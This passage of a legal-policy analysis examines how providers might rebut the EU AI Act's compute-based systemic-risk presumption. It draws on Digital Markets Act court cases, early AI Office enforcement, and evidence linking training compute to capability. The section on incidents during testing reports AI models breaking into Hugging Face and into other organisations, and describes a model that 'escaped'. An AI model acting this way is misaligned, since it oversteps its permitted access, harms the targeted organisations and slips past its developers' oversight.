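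The Commission had also disregarded general arguments that designation would burden a challenger with compliance costs and defeat the purpose of the DMA. The judges agreed with the Commission because these arguments were not related to any particular presumption. An AI provider that objects mainly to the cost of the systemic-risk duties would probably fail for the same reason.

### Late evidence and harmless errors

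In court, ByteDance presented new figures showing that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider the figures because ByteDance had not given them to the Commission. Companies can sometimes present new evidence in court in competition cases, but the judges held that the DMA is different because decisions under it must be fast and companies are supposed to send their arguments with the notification. However, a company may respond in court to a point in the decision that it could not comment on earlier.

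The rules require a company to say in its notification which requirement each argument concerns. ByteDance had sent the Commission a table about smaller competitors to show that TikTok was not an important gateway, so it could not use the same data in court to show that its position was not entrenched.

The court treated the Commission's mistakes more leniently. The Commission had wrongly called ByteDance's EU turnover and advertising evidence irrelevant. It had also found that ByteDance had an ecosystem without asking the company about this. Neither error changed the result, because the Commission had other sufficient reasons for its decision. A provider that wants to overturn a decision therefore has to show that an error could have affected the outcome, which is difficult when its own evidence was thin.

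### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in September 2024, and fifteen judges heard the case on 12 May 2026. The company argued that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not prove it wrong outright (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its lawyer again relied on multi-homing, saying that 70–80% of TikTok's users also use several other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok.

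On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges, recommended that they dismiss the appeal. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges are expected to rule in the coming months, and they follow such opinions in about four out of five cases.

In *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Schrepel (2026) explains that Biondi's opinion keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard but rewords it to require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" in their power to rebut the presumption. In companies' favour, Biondi concludes that the Commission cannot reject arguments that pass this test without opening a market investigation, although under Article 3(5) the Commission "may" open one. The Court had asked him to address only part of the appeal,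 so the judges will decide other points without his advice.

Schrepel objects that this standard has almost no legal history. In a collection of 1,061 judgments, he found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. Under ordinary EU competition law, the authority must prove an infringement and companies may bring new evidence to court, but the DMA reverses both rules. Schrepel accepts that the legislators designed the DMA this way, so he is criticising the law more than the opinion. The General Court answered that the Commission has to designate gatekeepers quickly, and could not do so if every doubt led to a long investigation. But because the standard has so little history, its use in the AI guidelines will depend heavily on the Court of Justice's decision about TikTok.

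ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its duties while the case was pending, but the court refused in February 2024. Designated companies get six months to comply with most duties, so most of ByteDance's duties for TikTok began in March 2024. By the time of Biondi's opinion, ByteDance had been subject to them for more than two and a half years, and the case still had no final ruling.

### Disputes over the basic facts

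Meta has had more success by attacking the basis of a designation. It challenged the designations of Messenger and of Marketplace, Facebook's classified ads service. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026) upheld Messenger's designation and annulled Marketplace's. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges accepted the Commission's counting method for Messenger. But they held that the Commission had not properly established that Marketplace was an important gateway, notably because the Commission's way of identifying business users no longer suited the platform after Meta changed it in 2023.

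The victory had little practical effect. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) notes that the Commission had withdrawn the designation a year earlier. It did so after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. The DMA lets the Commission reconsider a designation at any time if the facts change substantially. The AI Act has no equivalent provision for models classified by their compute.

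Apple argued that its App Store was several services, one for each type of device, and lost. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the judges treated the versions as one service because they all connect app developers with users. An AI provider that called each stage of training a new model, so that none passed 10^25 FLOP, would face a similar objection, because the European Commission counts the stages as one model.

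### Rebuttals that succeeded

The table lists the rebuttals in the Commission's announced decisions, counted by service. Companies may have made other arguments that the Commission did not announce, so the total is a minimum.

| Service | Company | Commission's decision on the rebuttal | Time from notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Alphabet | Accepted at once, September 2023 | About two months |
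| Outlook.com | Microsoft | Accepted at once, September 2023 | About two months |
| Samsung Internet Browser | Samsung | Accepted at once, September 2023 | About two months |
| iMessage | Apple | Accepted after an investigation, February 2024 | Just over seven months |
| Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | Accepted after an investigation, February 2024 | Just over seven months |
| X Ads | X | Accepted at once, May 2024 | About ten weeks |
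| TikTok Ads | ByteDance | Accepted at once, May 2024 | About ten weeks |
| X | X | Accepted after an investigation, October 2024 | Seven and a half months |
| Apple Ads and Apple Maps | Apple | Accepted at once, February 2026 | About ten weeks |
| TikTok | ByteDance | Rejected, September 2023 | About two months |
| Messenger and Marketplace | Meta | Rejected, September 2023 | About two months |

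The Commission accepted seven rebuttals at once and five after an investigation, and it rejected three. It accepted every rebuttal it investigated, so all those that passed the "manifestly" test have so far succeeded.

The success rate of 12 in 15 overstates how easy rebuttal is, because companies chose which services to contest and mostly chose their weaker ones. For most of the 22 services the Commission designated in September 2023, the owner presented no rebuttal. Alphabet, for instance, contested Gmail but not Google Search. The rate shows that a company with a good case can win, but it doesn't show that most services above the thresholds are wrongly presumed to be gateways.

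Every company that rebutted the presumption persuaded the Commission that its service was not an important gateway. These services had more users than the thresholds, but their user numbers were a poor guide to their importance, in most cases because they were small next to the market leader. Microsoft's data showed that Bing had 3.6% of online search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, while Edge had 5.8% of web browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. The Commission likewise found that Apple Maps had relatively low use in the EU and that Apple Ads had a very small part of the advertising market. The General Court of the European Union quoted Microsoft's data when ByteDance relied on the comparison with Bing and Edge. TikTok, by contrast, was half the size of its largest rivals and still growing.

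Alphabet and Microsoft rebutted the presumption for Gmail and Outlook.com, which have enormous numbers of users, because email runs on open standards. A business can write to a Gmail user from any email account, whereas it has to open a TikTok account to reach TikTok's users. Alphabet could therefore show that having many users didn't give it control over access to them, without claiming that Gmail was small.

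These comparisons used measures that the Commission could check and that covered the whole type of service. ByteDance's evidence on multi-homing was also numerical, but it would have been similar for its larger rivals. Eight months after losing on TikTok, ByteDance won on TikTok Ads, where it had a better case.

### Presumptions that companies must be able to rebut

EU courts had dealt with the limits of presumptions in older cartel cases. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may presume that a parent company controls the conduct of a wholly owned subsidiary, and so hold the parent liable for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. The parent can rebut this by proving that the subsidiary acted independently. In *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), the Court said that a presumption can be rebuttable even if the evidence needed is hard to produce. But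 it annulled the decision against Elf Aquitaine because the Commission had not properly explained why the company's evidence was insufficient. If the Commission could dismiss evidence that way, a parent would have no practical way to rebut the presumption. In ByteDance's case, the General Court applied a related rule from *Eturas* (2016), a case about travel agencies and a shared booking system. A company need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, though describing its own services is not such a step.

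### What carries over to AI models

The DMA decisions suggest that an AI provider should compare its model with the leading ones, not with the compute threshold. Alder, the imaginary company with a planned model at twice the threshold, should show that the leaders are far ahead on many tests. It should not rely on features that the leading models share, such as having many competitors. It should also present all its test results, because a few favourable ones would be open to the same objection as ByteDance's figures on registered businesses.

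The comparison is harder to make for AI. If Bing has 3.6% of searches, it is clearly small, because officials can count searches. Alder forecasts a score of 64% on a reasoning test where the best model scores 88%. That gap may be more like the one between Bing and Google or more like the one between TikTok and Instagram, depending on how hard the remaining questions are and whether the test covers the capabilities that matter.

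The Commission also already had three years of TikTok's user numbers on record, and the question was how to interpret them, whereas Alder has only a forecast. Biondi's wording would make rebuttal especially difficult for Alder, because extending a trend to 20 times more compute is an easily identifiable weakness, however carefully Alder does it. If the Commission applied that wording strictly, a provider could rarely rebut the presumption before its model was finished.

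A provider could argue that the General Court's high standard for rebuttal does not carry over to the AI Act. The General Court based that standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". The legislators had the DMA as a model in 2023 but did not copy "manifestly", and a court might take this as a sign that they wanted a lower standard. According to Schrepel, Biondi also called it "unfortunate" that the General Court used "exceptionally" to set the standard.

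The Commission could reply that the legislators left "manifestly" out of the AI Act because they left out the preliminary stage at which the DMA applies it. Article 52 of the AI Act goes straight to whether the company has demonstrated its case, which the DMA leaves until the end of a market investigation. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the argument for restoring the word through guidelines. Under the DMA, a company whose arguments pass the "manifestly" test goes on to a market investigation, while an AI provider whose arguments fail the test in the guidelines gets no such investigation, even if its evidence was promising but incomplete.

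The missing stage also means that an AI provider owes its duties while it waits for the Commission's answer, which has no deadline. Microsoft had no gatekeeper duties for Bing during the Commission's five-month investigation, because those duties follow designation. A wrong presumption therefore burdens an AI provider more, which is a reason for the Commission to demand less certainty before accepting a rebuttal. But a mistaken acceptance could leave a dangerous model outside the strict class, whereas a mistake about Bing would mainly have affected competition.

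The strict rule on late evidence fits the AI Act least well. Article 52(2) also requires providers to send any arguments with the notification, so the Commission could argue that anything later is inadmissible. According to Schrepel, Biondi applies this rule to all rebuttal evidence under the DMA, not only to evidence first presented in court. ByteDance could have sent its comparison of nine platforms in July 2023, because the figures already existed. But Alder notifies in March and cannot test its finished model until August. If the Commission rejected its forecast as too uncertain and then refused to consider the August results, Alder would have a strong argument, based on *Eturas* and *Elf Aquitaine*, that nobody in its position could rebut the presumption.

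## What providers and the Commission have done since August 2025

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet ruled on any rebuttal. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Matter | Position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Information from providers | The AI Office has received some and held talks with providers | Confirmed |
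| Number of models notified | No public figure known | Unknown |
| Rebuttals filed, accepted or rejected | None known | Unknown |
| Models designated by the Commission | None known | Unknown |
| List of systemic-risk models under Article 52(6) | The Act requires it, but no published version is known | Unknown |
| First formal requests for information | Sent in late August 2026 | Confirmed |
| Questions about classification in those requests | None reported | Unknown |
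| Investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Press reports in October, but the Commissioner still called investigations a possible next step in November | Reported, doubtful |

### Notifications and the missing list

In a FAQ on its enforcement powers, the European Commission mentions the duty to notify and then says that the AI Office has "received information" since August 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The information probably includes notifications, but the Commission does not confirm this, give a number or name any model.

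The number of notified models should be substantial. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Some older models may be missing, because the European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. For example, Meta may not yet have notified Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 and which is well above the threshold.

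Some providers may also have failed to notify. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the training data summaries that the Act requires them to publish, according to Bertuzzi (2026). *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, found 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one, a shortfall of about a third. Nobody outside the Commission can make a similar estimate for notifications, because providers file them confidentially.

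Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and confidential business information. The list must include models classified through compute as well as designated ones, but the Act sets no date for its first publication. Confidentiality is a good reason to leave out a model that a company has notified to the Commission but not announced publicly. It is a weaker reason to leave out models already on sale, although listing a model would suggest that its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which its provider may regard as a secret.

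### The start of enforcement

The Commission can now order providers to reduce risks, and can restrict or withdraw models, in addition to requesting information, evaluating models and imposing fines. It still describes informal dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. If it handles classification disputes the same way, it may settle many of them without a public decision.

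The Commission made procedural rules for general-purpose models a priority for 2026, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The implementing regulation on evaluations and fines followed, but the Commission has not announced an evaluation under it.

The scientific panel of 60 experts first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which an employee could use to report a training run that a company had failed to notify to the Commission. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the panel met again on 9 October and that the AI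 Office followed the panel's advice in sending requests for information. This kind of advice is not a qualified alert, and no qualified alert is publicly known.

The AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* relays an agency report that the EU has already added them, but Soares gives the more specific account. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. For an office of this size, the compute presumption spares staff much work because they do not have to prove the capabilities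 of tens of models, though every serious rebuttal would add some of that work back.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he is likely to have seen the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, supports this date by quoting Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on requests sent that week. A law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right if the press had covered the requests three days earlier. The firm may have taken the date from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend. The agency report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new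 AI powers* (2026), refers to 1 September, the date the Commission confirmed the requests.

The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, the AI Office asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On copyright, it asked how companies comply with EU rules and pressed them for the missing summaries of training data.

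The number of safety requests is unclear. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests on both subjects, but Euractiv and Mondaq give that figure for the copyright requests alone. The figure therefore cannot be used to count the companies with systemic-risk models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

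The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq says the same rule applies to certain AI systems, but that a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring a request. According to Euractiv, the Commission can impose that fine only after repeating the unanswered request. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied, so the difference has not mattered so far.

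No public account of the letters mentions questions about training compute or the reasons for a model's classification. Mätzler infers, however, that the AI Office expects providers to have checked for themselves whether their models are general-purpose and present systemic risk. He also reports that the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55. It must therefore already have had a provisional view of which providers those were, which it could have formed from notifications, informal talks or its own compute estimates.

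### Incidents during testing

The requests followed several incidents in which models attacked outside organisations during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own had gained access to three organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

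Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was investigating the two companies. In November, Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later. This suggests that the "investigating" Constantin reported meant asking the companies questions.

She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because companies do not always know what their AI agents are doing. A provider's failure to notify the Commission of a training run above 10^25 FLOP may be harder to discover than a hack, because there is no victim to complain.

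The incidents reopened the question of whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico partly agreed. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen takes a broader view in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), saying the rules cover a model's life cycle.

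If the official is right, the Commission would not enforce the systemic-risk duties against Alder from June, when its model passes the threshold, until the model's release. Waiting for a ruling on its rebuttal would then be much less of a burden for Alder. But an unnamed official's remark to journalists does not bind the Commission, and Alder would be unwise to rely on it.

### What the absence of decisions can show

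The Commission has not published a list of systemic-risk models, but it has sent some providers questions under Article 55 and received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Virkkunen. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only to systemic-risk models, so both companies seem to accept that at least some of their models belong in the class.

The lack of any public record of rebuttals is harder to interpret. The Digital Markets Act requires the Commission to publish its decisions on gatekeepers, so the successful rebuttals by Apple and Microsoft are on record. Article 52 of the AI Act requires only a list of the models in the class, which the Commission has not published. If a provider has rebutted the presumption, the only public sign might be its model's absence from that list. A rebuttal could also have been pending for a year, since the Commission has no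 deadline. Or no provider may have filed one. The leading developers could hardly deny that their models are advanced, and those with weaker models may prefer to comply, or may not have notified the Commission at all.

For these reasons, the lack of recorded challenges or successful rebuttals does not show that the presumption is accurate or that rebuttal is impossible. A dispute is most likely to become public if a provider loses before the Commission and goes to court, because the EU courts publish notices of new cases.

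The lack of public announcements is better evidence about designations, because the Commission announced its gatekeeper designations prominently and would have good reason to announce the first AI model it placed in the strict class on its own initiative. It probably has not designated a model below the threshold, although some researchers have proposed that it do so.

### ESM3

The proposal comes from *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026). The company EvolutionaryScale built ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research, and the company offers versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters through an interface with safety filters.

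Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including the design of a pathogen. They think the provider should have to assess and reduce this risk, but conclude that the Act does not currently require this. They suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b).

To do so, the Commission would first have to find that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Other companies can build it into their own systems, so the doubt is about its generality. Here the paper relies on Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data), should count as general. Taken literally, the recital would also cover a large weather model, which the Commission's guidelines exclude. A better test is whether predicting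 a protein's structure, describing its function and designing a new one are distinct tasks or variations on one. The Act does not specify how different tasks must be.

The guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not general-purpose, because their indicator requires a model to generate language and ESM3 does not. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 "plainly" cannot qualify, since the guidelines exclude even some models that produce speech. This does not follow, because the guidelines exclude those models for performing few tasks, and they allow case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore find that ESM3 is general-purpose, but it would have to explain why it departed from its usual indicator. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal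 treatment.

The paper's compute figure also needs correction. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D gives only 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size, so the developer would have had to run through the data about 165 times to reach 1.07 × 10^24. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for the 98-billion-parameter version, which is much closer, so the published figure probably belongs to that version. The correction weakens the paper's argument because it puts the version that anyone can download well below the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, while the 98-billion-parameter version, which is above the indicator, is available only through the company's filtered service.

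If ESM3 passed this first test, the Commission would then consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Qureshi and colleagues rely on two of them: the type of input and output, and the evidence of capability. The table compares the case against all seven.

| Criterion | Evidence on ESM3 | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4 billion to 98 billion | Weak, especially for the open version |
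| (b) Data | 771 billion tokens | Weak by size; quality would need separate evidence |
| (c) Compute | About 10^24 FLOP at most | Against, at roughly a tenth of the threshold |
| (d) Input and output | Protein sequences, structures and functions | In favour, since the annex names biological sequences |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Leading results in protein design | In favour within biology, but no comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models |
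| (f) Business reach | No figures in the paper | Unproven |
| (g) Registered users | No figures in the paper | Unproven |

The case therefore depends on whether a model that excels in one dangerous field can have capabilities "equivalent" to those of the most advanced general models. The Commission could argue that it can, because the annex would have little reason to mention biological sequences if only all-round ability counted. The provider could reply that biological sequences are just one kind of input a general model might handle, and that the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the leading models rather than assessing its dangers.

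The evidence of danger is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues base their ratings on ESM3's documentation and call them subjective. They have not measured whether people with ESM3 get further than people without it, and they acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Such an analysis could support an alert from the scientific panel, but a designation would need more evidence.

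The paper calls designation the easiest short-term remedy and proposes combining it with revised guidelines that drop or broaden the language requirement. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, since the Commission could then designate ESM3 without contradicting its published view. The paper also proposes amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer, but it is the only one of these remedies that avoids the argument about generality.

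### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's language models raise the opposite problem. They are clearly general-purpose, but DeepSeek-V3 used only about a third of the threshold compute, counting its active parameters. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. The extra training would have needed about twice V3's compute to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. This is very unlikely given DeepSeek's own figures, which put the cost of that training at about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3.

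On these figures, R1 is the type of model that Article 51(1)(a) could classify by capability alone. DeepSeek could have argued that matching o1 on mathematics and coding tests did not make R1 equal to the most advanced models in general. The Commission would have had to prove otherwise, though it could have tested R1 itself because DeepSeek published the weights.

Timing weakened the case. The Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, seven months after R1's release, and DeepSeek also benefits from the extension to August 2027 for older models. OpenAI and others had released stronger models by August 2025, which suggests that an efficient model may match the leading ones for only a few months. That leaves the Commission little time to gather evidence, hear the provider and reach a decision.

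As far as is known, the Commission has taken no public position on R1. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of requests for information in August 2026, but the Commission did not name them. Financial Express mentions DeepSeek only as an example of the companies that the AI Office monitors.

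## How well training compute predicts advanced capability

The compute presumption is reliable if most models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP match the capabilities of the most advanced models and few models below that threshold do. Nobody can calculate its exact error rate, because the Commission has not published a list of models with high-impact capabilities. But public estimates show how many models the presumption covers, how far they are from the frontier, and how often a model's performance differs from what its training compute would predict.

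### Models above the threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that 33 models from 12 developers were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. In November 2026 its list still ended with models from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum. Epoch names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. It does not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

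In April 2026 the website Tech Jacks Solutions attributed a count of 12 models to Epoch. A month later, the website's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* reported that the count had more than doubled, to over 30. The count of 12 cannot be right, because Epoch's own list had passed 30 models by June 2025. The website may have mistaken the number of developers on the list, which is 12, for the number of models.

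Most of the 33 estimates are rough, because few companies publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For several language models, it estimated compute from test scores, so those entries cannot be used to test whether compute predicts capability. Epoch also searched for candidates partly on leaderboards of high-scoring models, so it would tend to miss models that were trained with a lot of compute but performed badly, for which the presumption would be wrong.

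In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that the largest training run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. That is only slightly more than the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year over the long run, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, so either growth has slowed or developers have kept larger runs secret.

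### Forecasts

Forecasters agree that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will grow quickly, but they disagree about the rate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

 

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers the higher threshold of 10^26. It projects the largest training run of each year from spending, hardware prices and the length of the run, then assumes the year's other models will be distributed below it as they were in the past. If recent trends continue, about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection falls to 61 if spending levels off and rises to 528 if investors come to expect widespread automation.

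The widest range comes from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. It forecasts the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and its forecasts run from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing.

The Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one staff member for each of the 33 models on Epoch's list. With 103 to 306 models, there would be roughly three to eight models per staff member.

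### False positives

A false positive is a model above the threshold that does not match the most advanced models. False positives become more common as the frontier rises further above a fixed threshold. When negotiators chose 10^25 in December 2023, the largest training run on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. The threshold was a fifth of that run, and it is now a fiftieth or less of the largest run.

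Epoch's list gives a training compute figure for 25 of the 33 models. Only six of those used at least a tenth as much compute as Grok 3, and one of the six is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google has since replaced several times. The other 19, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, used less than a tenth as much. Using less compute does not prove that a model is less capable, but Erben and colleagues also conclude that the threshold captures too many models, including older ones that probably do not pose systemic risks.

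Some of these models belonged in the class when they were new and have since fallen behind. Others, like Alder's planned model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, will not be near the frontier even when they are new. This second group should grow as training becomes cheaper. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, and the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the same amount would cost about $2.8 million after three years, which many more companies could afford.

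### False negatives

A false negative is a model below the threshold that matches the most advanced models. Better training methods make such models easier to build by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months.

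The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reproduce a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

| Annual efficiency gain | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Measuring efficiency at the frontier would require repeating enormous training runs with both old and new methods, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. They add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a steady annual rate may be misleading.

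A 2026 model that matches the best performance of 2023 using 4 × 10^23 FLOP is not among the most advanced models of 2026, so the Act has not misclassified it. These figures therefore do not mean that the Act is missing a growing number of high-impact models. The model would be a false negative only if the law's purpose were to catch a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. That ability can still cause harm after better models exist, although society may become better at defending against it.

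To meet the Act's definition, a model just below the threshold has to match leading models that may have used 50 times more compute. General progress alone would take about three and a half years to close that gap if compute efficiency triples each year, or just over two years if it grows sixfold. The leading models will also have improved by then. A model below 10^25 can therefore match the current leaders only if its developer has an advantage that the leading developers lack.

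Improvements after the main training run can give a developer an advantage worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler. DeepSeek's R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 while staying well below the threshold, relied heavily on additional training after the main run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this training took about 20% of R1's compute, but DeepSeek's later cost figures suggest about 5%. Leading developers can adopt the same methods, so the advantage may not last long.

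Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to be widely available within a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. Such a model would often be below the threshold. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. Whether this counts as a failure of the presumption depends on whether the law is meant to identify the newest capabilities or dangerous ones.

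A small model can also match a large one on a single test without being as capable overall. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training with about 2% more compute. Small models seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects, so this result alone would not make the model high-impact.

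### How closely performance follows compute

The evidence that compute predicts capability is strongest when the training method stays the same. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within about eight months. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* treats them as a natural experiment and finds that performance rises predictably with compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was also on or above the trend. A developer can therefore forecast its own models' performance fairly well, which supports the scaling analyses that the Commission accepts in notifications.

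The presumption applies to models from different developers and years, which makes capability harder to predict from compute. An analysis by Epoch AI provides a rough test. Epoch fitted curves to the scores of models with known compute, leaving out one model or family at a time, and estimated the compute of each omitted model from its scores. If compute determined performance, the estimates would be close to the true figures.

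| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 when left out alone; 4.6 × 10^25 when left out with its family |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.0. This error is larger than the usual error in counting operations, since Erben and colleagues find that estimates from hardware and from parameters differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B performed like models above the threshold, although both were below it.

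An error of 2.2 times matters a great deal for a model at 1.5 × 10^25 and very little for one at 5 × 10^26. The presumption is therefore weakest just above the threshold, where many new models from smaller companies will be. However, the test involved only a few language models, and Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering. Training compute may predict the capability of those models less well.

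### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A model can be more capable than one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor, although it was the better model. OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model instead of making the main training run larger. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

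Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT release was about 100 times larger than the one before, and that continuing the pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Grok 4 was trained with record compute, but reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals.

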